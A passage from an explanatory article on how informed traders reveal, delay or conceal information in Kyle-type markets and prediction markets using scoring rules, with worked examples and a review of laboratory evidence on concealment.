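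Suppose the value has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then β is 100 and λ is 0.005, so every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by 5. An insider who knows the value is 70 buys 100 × 20 = 2,000 shares at an expected price of 60, for an expected profit of 20,000. The third column of the table gives the profit from other orders at the same λ.

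| Shares bought | Expected final price | Expected profit, one price for all shares | Expected profit, each share at its own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 15,000 | 17,500 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 65 | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| 4,000 | 70 | 0 | 40,000 |

In Kyle's auction, an order for 4,000 shares would move the expected price to the insider's belief of 70 and earn nothing, because the insider would pay 70 for every share. Buying one more share beyond 2,000 gains the insider 10 but raises the price of the other 2,000 by 0.005 each, a total of 10, which cancels the gain. Under a market scoring rule, moving the price to the insider's belief is the best single trade, because buying more shares does not raise the price of the earlier ones. The last column applies the scoring rule's method of payment to the same price line. Market makers who had to break even could not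 keep offering such terms without a subsidy.

Now suppose the principal pays the same insider by a proper scoring rule, which deducts the squared difference between its estimate and the final value. The deduction is zero if the insider reports the final value of 70, and 100 if it reports 60, the expected price when it trades.

Market makers set the price at the asset's expected value given everything they have seen, even when informed traders withhold information, so a principal who compared many such prices with later values would find no bias. Good calibration is therefore poor evidence that informed traders have revealed everything they know.

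### Many rounds

With several rounds of trading, the insider must consider how each order affects later prices. Kyle shows that before each round the insider's expected future profit is α(*v* − *p*)² + δ, where *v* is the asset's value, *p* is the latest price, and α and δ depend on the remaining rounds. An order that moves *p* closer to *v* now therefore reduces later profit.

Solving Kyle's equations for two rounds, with the same total variance of noise orders as before, shows how much the insider holds back. The table compares the insider with a myopic trader, who faces the same pricing rules but treats each round as the last. Both traders know that the value is 70.

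| | Insider who plans ahead | Myopic trader |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in round 1 | 943 | 1,532 |
| Expected price after round 1 | 56.2 | 60 |
| Expected profit in round 1 | 13,100 | 15,300 |
| Expected profit in round 2 | 9,000 | 5,200 |
| Total | 22,100 | 20,500 |

The insider gives up 2,200 in profit in the first round to gain 3,800 in the second. Its first trade removes only 31% of the variance, and 35% remains after both rounds.

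As the rounds become more frequent, the model approaches continuous trading and its solution becomes simpler. If the trading day runs from time 0 to time 1, the variance remaining at time *t* is (1 − *t*)σᵥ². Information enters the price at a constant rate, and the price reaches the true value only at the close. The insider who knows the value is 70 expects the price to be 60 at midday and 65 three-quarters of the way through. Anyone who doesn't know *v* cannot see this drift, because to them the price looks like a random walk.

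The insider now expects to make 25,000. Averaged over all the values it might have seen, its expected profit is σᵥσᵤ, or 10,000 in this example, which is double the average for a single round. Part of the gain comes from waiting for noise traders to push the price the wrong way and then trading in the opposite direction. *The Value of Information* (2026) derives this product of standard deviations as a special case of a more general formula.

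In continuous time, price impact has to stay constant through the day. If orders moved the price less in the afternoon than in the morning, the insider could sell a few shares in the morning, push the price well below 70, and then buy many more in the afternoon while the price hardly rose. Its profit would have no limit, which is impossible if market makers break even. If impact were going to rise, the insider would trade on everything it knew beforehand. Later orders would then not move the price at all, which contradicts the rise. In this equilibrium the insider gains nothing by bluffing. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) adds that the insider also gains nothing by mixing random trades into its orders, unless it must disclose its trades afterwards.

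The reason to trade gradually still holds for a prediction-market contract, even though its value is not normally distributed. In *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model*, Viswanathan and Xing (2026) allow any distribution of value, including one with two outcomes, and find the same conflict between the profit from a precise signal and what they call the information leakage cost of trading on it. More noise trading makes orders easier to hide, so the informed trader pays for better information. Vives also describes a model by Kerry Back and Shmuel Baruch in which market makers see each trade separately and the asset has two possible values. In this model, the informed trader randomises between trading and waiting, and the results come close to Kyle's when trades are small and frequent.

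A principal who needs an estimate at midday would get a much more accurate one by scoring the insider's reports than by using the price in Kyle's model, which has an average squared error of 50 at that point. If the principal scored a report every hour, the insider would state 70 in the first hour, because repeating the public estimate of 50 would lower its score by 400 each time. A single scored report gives less reason to hurry, because an agent that can choose when to submit it loses nothing by waiting, and should wait if it expects to learn more.

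### Rivals who know the same thing

Kyle's insider can trade gradually because no one else knows *v*. If a second insider also knows *v*, each earns less when the other trades first. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that such rivals reveal most of their information very quickly. In the limit, as the time between rounds goes to zero, they reveal all of it immediately.

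Competition brings the expected price closer to the true value even in a single round. With *M* equally informed traders, each maximises its own profit given the others' orders and buys (*v* − *m*)/((*M* + 1)λ) shares. Together they move the expected price *M*/(*M* + 1) of the way to the true value. In the example, one informed trader would bring it to 60, two to 63.3 and ten to about 68.

With two rounds of trading, the first round removes 56% of the variance when there are two insiders and 31% when there is one. After the second round, 15% remains with two insiders and 35% with one. Each of the two insiders still gains something by waiting, but shares that gain with the other. When trading is nearly continuous, waiting gains them almost nothing, and Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994) point out in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* that two insiders are enough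 to produce this result.

The later paper also shows that a lone insider who dislikes risk trades heavily at first, so prices become informative early. Trading gradually would bring a higher expected profit, but noise traders might push the price towards the true value before the insider had finished buying.

When equally informed insiders compete and trade frequently, the market price comes close to the belief a scoring rule would elicit. Two insiders paid by a scoring rule would each report 70 at once, so the principal would pay twice for the same information. In the market, competition between the insiders eliminates most of their profit.

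### Rivals who know different things

Traders who have studied the same company or election often hold different evidence. In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) gave each insider its own imperfect signal. The insiders compete for profit and learn about one another's signals from the flow of orders. In *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, Choi and Larsen (2026) use a version of this model in which the share's value is the public estimate plus the sum of all the insiders' signals. The insiders could calculate this value exactly by pooling their signals, but none of them knows it alone.

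An insider can subtract its own order from total order flow, so it learns faster from trading than market makers, who cannot. An aggressive trade therefore reveals more to a rival insider than to the market. Vives describes the result as a waiting game in which each insider hopes the other will reveal its information first.

The insiders also end up trading in opposite directions. Suppose the public estimate is 50 and two insiders have signals of +15 and −5, so the share is worth 60. In equilibrium, each trades on the difference between its own signal and half of the price change so far. When the price is close to 60, half the change is about 5. The first insider's signal is 10 above that, so it buys, and the second's is 10 below, so it sells at about the same rate. Their orders nearly cancel, so the total order contains little information.

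Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the model in continuous time. They found that from some point in the day onwards, the price contains less information than it would if a single insider had all the signals. For two insiders, the equation that Choi and Larsen give for their solution has a simple answer. If the correlation between the signals is *r*, the share of the original variance left at time *t* is

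1 / (1 − *c* log(1 − *t*)), where *c* = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*).

The table compares this with the case of a single insider who knows everything.

| Part of the day elapsed | One insider | Two insiders, correlation 0.8 | Two insiders, unrelated signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% left | 28% left | 78% left |
| 50% | 50% | 14% | 59% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 18% |

Insiders with similar signals race to trade at first, and the price becomes less informative than it would be with a single insider only in the last few per cent of the day. If their signals are unrelated, the price is less informative all day. So much private information remains near the close that market makers protect themselves with very high price impact, and trading becomes almost impossible.

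For thirty years, these results lacked a proof that Foster and Viswanathan's model with separate trading rounds has an equilibrium. Choi and Larsen proved in July 2026 that it does, and that this equilibrium approaches the continuous-time one as the rounds become more frequent. Their proofs cover the case where insiders have equally good signals and every pair of signals has the same correlation.

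Scoring each insider individually would end the waiting game, because each would state its best estimate at once. A principal who knew how the signals were related could infer the two signals from the two estimates and add them to get the true value before the first trade.

### Information that will not keep

An insider gains by waiting only if its information will still be private later. If there were an even chance in the two-round example that the company would announce the value between rounds, the insider should buy 1,285 shares in the first round instead of 943, at the same prices. If the announcement were certain, it should buy 1,532, like the myopic trader. Market makers who knew of the risk would expect more informed buying and raise their price impact, so the insider's first-round buying would increase by less.

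Vives discusses a model by Minh Chau and Dimitri Vayanos in which the insider keeps receiving new information indefinitely. The more often the insider can trade, the faster it reveals what it knows, and with frequent enough trading the price reflects nearly all of it. Price impact in their model is the same whether the insider trades quickly or slowly, so even slight impatience makes it hurry. The insider may be impatient because its information could go out of date or leak, or because it prefers profit now to profit later. The slow release in Kyle's model therefore depends on the insider receiving all its information at once and on that information staying secret until a known date.

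A private poll taken the night before an election resembles the even-chance example, while knowledge of a slow legal process is closer to Kyle's original case. The expiry date doesn't affect what a scored forecaster should report. The forecaster only has to submit its forecast before the question closes.

### Publishing after buying

Some traders must close their positions before the truth comes out, perhaps because they have borrowed shares and pay for every day they keep them. Private information is worthless to such a trader if it stays private until then. Kovbasyuk and Pagano (2014), in *Advertising Arbitrage*, model an investor whose trades are too small to move the price. The investor buys on private evidence, publishes it, and then has to sell before the asset pays off.

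Suppose an investor has evidence pointing to a value of 70, while other investors expect 50 and would consider the evidence as reliable as their own prior estimate. If none of them read it, the expected resale price stays at 50 and the investor earns nothing from the evidence. If half of them read it, the expected price is 56.7, and if all of them do, it is 60. A larger audience also makes the resale price less vulnerable to noise traders, so the investor can safely take a bigger position. Together, these effects make expected profit proportional to the square of the share of investors who are informed. An investor who publishes at all therefore wants everyone to read the evidence, and will give it away instead of selling it.

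The investor will sometimes prefer to keep information private. If noise traders have already driven the price far above what the evidence justifies, the better trade may be to sell and wait for the price to fall. Publishing good news about the asset would then work against the investor's position.

Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, provide the clearest examples. In July 2014 Gotham City Research published evidence of accounting fraud at the Spanish company Gowex. The share price collapsed and the company filed for bankruptcy. Kovbasyuk and Pagano also cite a study by Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian of 31 professional investors who bet against 124 US companies between 2006 and 2011 and then published reports on them. The investors earned substantial excess returns, especially when their reports contained hard information. These returns fit the model, but they are weaker evidence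 that the reports were accurate, because a trader who closes a position quickly can also profit from a convincing mistake.

Hard information matters because readers can check it. A market guru who offers only opinions can criticize a good share to push its price down, buy it, and sell it later at a higher price. Kovbasyuk and Pagano note that this strategy requires a long horizon, and that other research finds that short-horizon speculators tell the truth even when nobody can verify it.

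Even an investor who gains from publicity discloses selectively. Readers have limited attention, and in the model the investor never publicises more assets than each reader can follow. It chooses the assets that offer the most profit for the attention they require, which favours large mispricings and evidence that is easy to understand. It keeps what it knows about the other assets private. A forecaster with a separate proper score on each asset would report on all of them, and would have no reason to buy before reporting.

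## When do traders reveal at once, wait or bluff?

In a market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price only once does best to move it to their true belief. A trader who gets a second turn should still reveal their belief at once if they hold some kinds of evidence, but should reveal nothing on the first turn if they hold others. Building a market from a proper score therefore prevents only some of the delay found in Kyle's model, where an insider trades slowly under a different pricing rule.

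The smallest market in which this can happen has two traders and three turns. Alice may move the price, then Bob may, then Alice may again. The market uses the log score with base-2 logarithms, so profits are in bits, and it opens at the probability that the public evidence supports. Alice and Bob are risk-neutral and have no stake in the event outside the market. They share a common prior, meaning they agreed on all probabilities before receiving their signals. Each knows how the other's signal relates to the event but not what the other has seen, and both know the order of turns.

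Bob has only one turn, so he moves the price to his belief. Alice does the same on her last turn, which leaves only her first move to work out.

### Two halves of an answer

Suppose the event happens only if two independent fair bits are both 1. Alice sees one bit, Bob sees the other, and the market opens at 0.25.

If Alice reveals her bit at once and it is a 1, she moves the price to 0.5. She earns log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 if the event happens and log₂(0.5/0.75) = −0.585 if it does not, which averages 0.208. If her bit is a 0, she knows the event cannot happen, so she moves the price to 0 and earns log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. Her expected profit before she sees her bit is therefore 0.311. Bob can work out the answer from her trade, which leaves her nothing to gain on the third turn.

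If Alice leaves the price at 0.25, Bob moves it to 0 when he has a 0 and to 0.5 when he has a 1. A price of 0 is already correct, so Alice earns nothing. From 0.5, she can move the price to the correct value, either 0 or 1, and earn log₂(1/0.5) = 1. Bob has a 1 half the time, so her expected profit is 0.5.

Alice does better to wait whichever bit she holds. Even if she holds a 0, and so is certain the event will not happen, she does better to leave the price at 0.25 for now.

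### Two readings of one coin

Now suppose someone has tossed a fair coin out of sight, and the event is that it landed heads. Alice and Bob each receive a signal that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

If Alice trades first on a signal of heads, she moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 and expects a profit of 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.278. She expects the same profit from a signal of tails.

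If she waits, Bob moves the price first, say to 0.8. Alice's signal agrees with his 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). When it does, the probability of heads is 0.64/0.68, or 0.941, and she earns an expected 0.117 by moving the price there from 0.8. The other 32% of the time, the two signals cancel out, and she earns an expected 0.322 by moving the price back to 0.5. Her expected profit from waiting is 0.68 × 0.117 + 0.32 × 0.322 = 0.182, so she should trade first.

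| Expected profit in bits | Two halves of an answer | Two readings of one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reveals first | 0.311 | 0.278 |
| Alice waits for Bob | 0.500 | 0.182 |
| Alice and Bob together | 0.811 | 0.461 |

The traders' total profit depends only on where the price starts and ends, so it is the same whoever goes first. Alice therefore earns most when she leaves the least for Bob.

### Why the order matters

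All four numbers also follow from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. A trader's expected profit under the log score is how much their information reduces this entropy.

| Average entropy | Two halves of an answer | Two readings of one coin |
|---|---|---|
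| At the start | 0.811 | 1 |
| After one signal | 0.500 | 0.722 |
| After both signals | 0 | 0.539 |

In the first example, the second signal removes more uncertainty than the first. In the second example, it removes less.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use this link to give a short test of when to reveal. The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. What Alice gains by going first instead of last equals

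(mutual information between the two signals) − (mutual information between them once the outcome is known).

The two bits are independent, so the first term is zero. They become related once the outcome is known. For example, if the event did not happen, a trader who holds a 1 can tell that the other holds a 0. This makes the second term 0.189, which is what Alice loses by going first. For the coin, the two readings usually agree, which makes the first term 0.096. Once the coin is known, only the independent errors remain, so the second term is zero and Alice gains 0.096 by going first.

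### Truthful betting as an equilibrium

Chen and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They look for equilibria, in which each trader's strategy is the best reply to the other traders' strategies and the traders' beliefs follow from those strategies.

Signals are conditionally independent if they are unrelated once the outcome is known. For example, suppose 1% of a batch of products break in the first month if the batch uses good materials, and 10% if it uses poor ones. Each customer knows whether their own product broke. With such signals, truthful betting is an equilibrium, in which everyone moves the price to their own probability on their first turn. It is the only equilibrium if every signal is informative and different signals lead to different beliefs. The result holds for any finite number of traders and turns, because all the people who trade between two of one trader's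 turns act like a single trader with a larger signal. It also holds when the market has no fixed last turn, provided that traders reveal all their information at some point in the equilibrium.

Signals are unconditionally independent if they are unrelated before the outcome is known. Votes are a rough example, since each voter decides separately and the votes together determine the result. With such signals, truthful betting is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once. In a market with no fixed last turn, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades. If one did, the second-to-last trader to reveal something would gain by misleading the last and then trading again. Both results assume that each trader's signal always matters, whatever the others have seen. Truthful betting also fails in the two-bit example, which doesn't meet this condition because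 Alice's bit is irrelevant when Bob has a 0.

### Bluffing and silence

To see why truthful betting fails, suppose Bob believes that Alice always bets truthfully. If Alice has a 0, she can move the price to 0.5, as if she had a 1, at a loss of 0.585. If Bob has a 1, he concludes that both bits are 1 and moves the price to 1. Alice then moves it to 0. Under the log score, her profit and Bob's loss are both unlimited, so Bob cannot safely trust her first move.

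With two readings of a coin, the same trick loses money even if Bob fully believes it. If Alice's signal is heads and she moves the price to 0.2 instead of 0.8, she expects to earn 1.2 bits less on her first turn. Bob then combines his own signal with the tails signal he thinks she has, and she corrects the price on her last turn for an expected gain of 0.809 bits. Overall she expects to lose 0.113 bits, whereas honesty would earn her an expected 0.278. Bob's signal probably agrees with hers, so his trade tends to undo some of her bluff before she can profit from it.

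Chen and colleagues use this comparison in their proof. Compared with honesty, a bluff first loses Alice the relative entropy between her true belief and the one she pretends to have. It later gains her the average relative entropy between her belief and Bob's after he has added his signal. When the signals are independent, the gain is at least as large as the loss, so a bluff against a trusting Bob never does worse than honesty. It does strictly better when every signal always matters.

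Bob can protect himself by discounting Alice's bets. Chen and colleagues work out a version of the two-bit game in which Alice may only bet truthfully or act as if she had a 1. In equilibrium, she bluffs one time in three when she has a 0. So when Bob has a 1 and sees a price of 0.5, he raises it only to 0.75. Alice loses 0.585 by bluffing, but half the time she then earns log₂(1/0.25) = 2 by correcting Bob, so she nets 0.415 on average. She would earn the same by moving the price to 0 at once, so she is willing to do either.

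An Alice who is free to stay silent can do better.

| Alice's first turn in the two-bit game | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals her bit | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Bluffs one time in three with a 0 | 0.415 | 0.396 |
| Leaves the price alone | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, show that with independent signals, silence is what Alice chooses in every equilibrium of the three-turn game. Any first move that carries information, true or false, leaves Bob with more profit than no move at all. They also show how Bob must respond to unexpected moves for silence to be her best choice. Applied to the two bits, their formula has a Bob with a 1 answer a first price of *r* by moving to 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*). Alice's expected profit, whichever bit she has, is then

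log₂(4/3) + ½ log₂[(1 − *r*)(1 + 2*r*)],

which is highest when *r* is 0.25, the opening price.

Alice loses nothing by withholding her signal on her first turn, and waiting is more profitable than revealing it whenever the signal will be worth more after Bob has traded. A bluff costs her money at once, and it beats honesty only if Bob believes her enough to move the price the wrong way and his own signal does not correct most of the error. With independent signals, bluffing is profitable if Bob is too trusting, but Alice does better to wait if he understands her incentives.

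Many real signals are neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent. For a three-turn market in which Alice has two possible signals, Gao and colleagues show that in any equilibrium she must bet truthfully, stay silent or mix. When she mixes, she always moves the price part of the way to her belief after one of the signals. After the other, she sometimes makes that same move, against her own evidence, and sometimes bets truthfully. Gao and colleagues do not prove that such a market always has an equilibrium, but they give an example with a truthful one, where Alice's expected payoff is 0.112 if she reveals first and 0.092 if she waits.

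### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, replace these separate cases with one condition. They define the value of a signal as the expected score of someone who knows it and reports honestly. The extra value of Bob's signal is how much it raises the expected score of someone who already has other information. Signals are substitutes if this extra value falls as that person knows more, and complements if it rises. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, two barometers are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and neither reveals much alone.

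The definition has to cover partial information, because Alice can reveal part of what she knows. Suppose she and Bob have both read the same unpublished court ruling, and each also has half of the answer to a second question. Taken whole, their signals might count as substitutes, but Alice would want to trade on the ruling before Bob does and keep her half of the other answer for later. Kong and Schoenebeck mention an earlier result of their own in which the owner of even a single bit wants to reveal part of it immediately and part of it last. Signals are strong substitutes if the extra value of one does not rise as other information is revealed, even when that information is only part of a signal or a randomly blurred version of one. They are strong complements if the extra value does not fall under the same conditions.

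Chen and Waggoner prove four results for markets based on any strictly proper score:

- If signals are strict, strong substitutes, every equilibrium is "all-rush". Each trader reveals everything before the next newcomer's first turn, whoever the traders are and whatever order they trade in.
- If signals are not strong substitutes, some trading order has no all-rush equilibrium.
- If signals are strict, strong complements, every equilibrium is "all-delay". Each trader reveals nothing until the trader who leaves just before them has taken their last turn.
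- If signals are not strong complements, some trading order has no all-delay equilibrium.

The results about complements and the claim that some orders have no all-rush equilibrium use a stricter kind of equilibrium, which rules out empty threats. All four results assume that traders can work out one another's signals from honest prices.

The proof that some trading order has no all-rush equilibrium again uses Alice and Bob. If signals are not strong substitutes, Alice can reveal part of her information so that Bob's signal adds less value than it would after full disclosure. Bob then earns less, and because the total is fixed, Alice earns more by holding back the rest until her last turn.

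Under all-delay, the trader who finishes first has no reason to wait, because nobody else will reveal anything before that trader's last turn. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have independent signals and trade in that order, twice each. Under Gao and colleagues' result, Alice can reveal her signal on either of her turns, but Bob waits until the fifth turn and Carol until the sixth. In the worst equilibrium, Alice also waits until her second turn, so the price does not move for the first three turns.

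The same incentives appear wherever people earn money by improving on the last answer. Chen and Waggoner apply their results to machine-learning contests that pay each entrant for reducing the error of the current model. They also discuss a question-and-answer forum where the asker rewards whoever posts the answer that finally satisfies them. Contributors with overlapping knowledge hurry to post, while those with complementary knowledge wait for others to post.

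Scoring each trader separately would end the wait, as it would for insiders who hold different evidence. If the principal pays Alice and Bob the log score of a sealed report minus that of the opening price, the expected cost in the two-bit example is 0.622 bits, compared with 0.811 for the market. For the two readings of a coin, it is 0.556, compared with 0.461, because the principal pays twice for the information the readings share. Chen and colleagues measure complementarity by the ratio of the sealed cost to the market cost, where a value below 1 indicates complements. The ratio is 0.77 for the two bits and 1.21 for the coin. Sealed scoring therefore costs less in the case where the market would be slow, but the principal must combine the reports.

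### Choosing the score to make traders hurry

Whether signals are substitutes depends on both the signals and the scoring rule. Conditionally independent signals are always strong substitutes under the log score, but Chen and Waggoner show that this is not always true under the Brier score. The table gives Alice's expected profit when an event has a prior probability of 0.9 and the two traders' signals are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors.

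| Market | Alice reveals first | Alice waits for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, in bits | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Brier score | 0.0152 | 0.0190 |

One unfavourable signal lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.69, and a second lowers it to 0.36. The Brier score gives the second, larger change more relative weight than the log score does. A principal who switched the market's scoring rule from log to Brier would therefore give Alice a reason to wait, even with the same evidence.

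Independent signals are strong complements under both scores, but not under every rule. Suppose an event happens if at least one of two fair bits is 1, and the forecast is used only to decide whether to buy a contract at 0.75. A buyer who knows one bit buys if it is 1 and expects to gain 0.125. Knowing the second bit adds only 0.0625 to that expected gain, so the bits are not complements here.

Chen and Waggoner prove that for some signals, no score a principal could choose would make traders reveal at once. Suppose an event happens when exactly one of two fair bits is 1. One bit alone leaves the probability at 0.5, but both together determine whether the event happens, so no scoring rule can make the first bit worth more than the second. Chen and Waggoner also show that, when partial information counts too, only redundant signals are substitutes under every scoring rule. Signals are redundant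 if any one of them tells a forecaster as much as all of them together. By contrast, some score makes signals complements unless they are partly redundant in this way.

When the signals allow it, a principal can encourage early trading by choosing a score whose convex curve *G* bends sharply near the opening price and less sharply further away. The first move away from the opening price then earns more than later refinements. To choose such a curve, the principal must know roughly what traders might have seen and how far it would shift their beliefs.

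### Prices that are right in the end

Since everyone is honest on their last turn, even a market where every trader delays can close at the right price. Gao and colleagues describe a more general result, published by the economist Michael Ostrovsky in 2012, for markets with a finite number of risk-neutral traders and no last turn. He proved that in any equilibrium of such a market, the price eventually reflects everything the traders know, provided that the security is "separable". Gao and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had shown that an equilibrium always exists in such a market.

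A security is separable if traders can never all expect the same value when that value might still be wrong. A security that pays if exactly one of two fair bits is 1 is not separable. If Alice and Bob each hold one bit, each believes the probability is 0.5 whatever their bit is, so neither has a reason to trade, and the price stays at 0.5 although together they know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this false consensus. A security that pays only if both bits are 1 is separable. A trader who holds a 0 expects it to pay nothing, so the two can agree only if both are sure it won't pay or both are sure it will, and either way they are right. A separable security must rule out false consensus for every possible prior, because trading changes beliefs and could otherwise lead traders into one.

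Separability guarantees that the price converges to the right value, but not how quickly. The contract on both bits is separable, yet Alice leaves its price at 0.25 until Bob has traded. If the market had no last turn, each trader could keep holding some information back for a later turn, and the price could approach the right value without reaching it after any finite number of trades. A principal who needs a forecast by a certain date may therefore get a price that reflects little of what the traders know.

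A price that has stopped moving is better evidence that it reflects what traders know when their signals are conditionally independent. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in this case, if each of *n* traders has at most ε bits of information left to add, all of them together have at most *n*ε. For example, if ten traders could each improve the price by at most 0.01 bits, they could improve it by at most 0.1 bits together. This limit does not hold when signals are complements. In the example of false consensus, neither trader could improve the price alone, but together they could improve it by one bit.

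Most of these results depend on traders knowing how one another's signals arise. If Bob did not know whether Alice had seen half of the answer or a noisy reading of the whole, he could not tell how far to trust her first move, and she could not tell whether waiting would earn her more. In equilibrium, traders have worked all this out. A trader who ignores later turns would bet truthfully in all these markets, but would lose money to one who plans ahead whenever the signals are complements.

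## How much do human traders hold back?

Traders in the models wait or bluff because they have worked out one another's incentives, which real traders may not do. Researchers can look for concealment by comparing prices with what the traders knew, but a price that doesn't reflect all of this information doesn't prove that anyone hid it. The traders may have been too cautious to bet much, failed to infer what others knew, or run out of money. To identify concealment, researchers have to record more than the final price, or vary the reward for waiting and see whether traders wait more when it is higher.

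Caution alone can keep information out of a price. Suppose a trader can say only that a probability lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and judges every trade by its worst case. At a price of 0.50, the trader won't buy because the contract might be worth 0.40, and won't sell because it might be worth 0.70. This would be true even if the market were about to close. In *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that traders who dislike this kind of uncertainty can stop a price from reflecting their combined information, even for the separable contracts that Ostrovsky's theorem covers. Their experimental markets supported this result.

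### Laboratory markets

Experimenters choose what each trader knows, so they can tell exactly which information a price fails to reflect. In the best-known design, from *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988), people traded certificates whose payout depended on which of three outcomes had occurred. Half the traders were told one outcome that had not occurred, and the other half were told the other, so together they knew which one had. Prices came to reflect this combined information in two of the three series of markets.

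Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated the two successful series with 144 students in 20 sessions, collecting about four times as much data as the original study. Neither series succeeded this time. The researchers then added a fourth series that combined the helpful features of those two.

| Series | Contracts | Same payout for every trader? | Plott and Sunder | Corgnet and colleagues |
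|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One for all outcomes | No | Failed | Not repeated |
| B | One for each outcome | No | Succeeded | Failed |
| C | One for all outcomes | Yes | Succeeded | Failed |
| D | One for each outcome | Yes | Not run | Succeeded |

Concealment probably doesn't explain the failures. Six of the twelve traders held each clue, and traders with the same clue should compete to use it first. The traders in series D had the same kind of clues and could delay just as easily, yet prices there were much closer to the full-information value. Over the eight sessions, those prices missed it by an average of 48 francs, the experiment's currency, on contracts that paid up to 525.

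Poor inference explains the pattern better. Suppose a certificate pays 50, 240 or 490 with equal probability, and the true value is 50. Traders who know it is not 240 value it at 270, and those who know it is not 490 value it at 145. To reach 50, they must notice that nobody is bidding as if they had ruled out 50. With a separate contract for each outcome, anyone who has ruled one out can sell that contract at any positive price. Two of the three prices then fall towards zero, so traders have little left to work out. In the replication of series B and C, prices were closer on average to those expected if traders used only their own clues than to full-information prices. Corgnet and colleagues warn that series D also needs an independent replication, since the original results had looked just as convincing.

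In an earlier experiment, reported in Plott and Sunder's *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982), some traders knew the outcome before trading opened, but the others did not know who these insiders were. Once the traders had been through the same conditions several times, prices adjusted almost immediately, and the insiders earned hardly more than anyone else. Competition between equally informed insiders should produce this result.

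In *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) gave each signal to a single trader, with traders taking turns as the insider. Prices settled at a customary level uncorrelated with the asset's value. The lone insider in Kyle's model trades slowly but still brings the price to the true value by the close, so that kind of slow trading can't explain a price that never responds. There must be another cause, perhaps that the other traders were unwilling to learn from orders.

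Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, used 664 experimental markets from five studies to estimate that prices typically contained almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. This gap is consistent with concealment, since traders have no reason to hide what everyone already knows. But the gap could also arise because traders don't have to infer public information from other people's trades, and all of them can trade on it. The estimate therefore measures how much private information failed to reach the price but doesn't identify the reason.

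### Changing the reason to wait

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, came closer to testing motive. They ran laboratory markets that used market scoring rules and varied whether traders' signals were substitutes, which traders should in theory reveal at once, or complements, which they should hold back. They also varied whether people traded in a fixed order, as Alice and Bob did, or whenever they liked.

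When people traded in a fixed order, they delayed more if their signals were complements, and the price took longer to reflect what they knew. They did not bluff more, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that waiting is better than bluffing against an opponent who understands the game. People may also have disliked losing money immediately for an uncertain gain later. Whether traders were asked to state a probability or to buy and sell contracts made no significant difference to performance, as the theory predicts, since the two forms offer the same payments.

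The result is the best laboratory evidence that people withhold information for profit, but it has an alternative explanation. A person with half of an answer may trade little at first because they can infer little from it, not because they plan to profit later. The effect also disappeared when people could trade at any time. Traders then don't know who will trade next or last, which makes a plan to wait riskier and harder to form. Real exchanges also let people trade at any time, so the evidence for strategic delay comes from the version of the experiment that resembles them less.

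### Markets against scored reports

If profit made traders conceal a great deal, forecasters paid for their reports should do better as a group than traders. *Prediction Markets: Alternative Mechanisms for Complex Environments with Few Traders* (Healy, Linardi and colleagues, 2010) found in the laboratory that a repeated poll was more accurate than a market with an order book when the information was complex and there were few participants. In the poll, people reported, saw the group's result and reported again. The poll and the market differed in how people learned from each other as well as in how they were paid, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payment.

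Collecting individual forecasts can also be less accurate than trading. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave people different parts of the information needed to calculate an asset's value exactly. Prices from continuous trading were clearly more accurate than the mean or median of the individual forecasts. Averaging is a poor way to combine pieces of an answer, even when every report is honest. In the example of an event that happens exactly when two fair bits are both 1, suppose two people each see a different bit and both bits are 1. Each person reports 0.5, so the average is too, although together they know the event will happen.

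The largest comparison comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction markets with prediction polls, in which forecasters state probabilities and receive Brier scores, and an algorithm combines their forecasts. In the final season, the polls and a market based on the logarithmic scoring rule were statistically tied. The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of system, as small groups with outstanding records beat crowds three times as large under both systems.

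A tie suggests that concealment did little damage in this tournament, but it may be weak evidence about markets with real insiders. Evidence about world events is mostly public, so the traders probably had little private information to hide. The polls also had the advantage that their forecasters worked in teams and received team scores as well as individual ones, which gave them a reason to share what they found.

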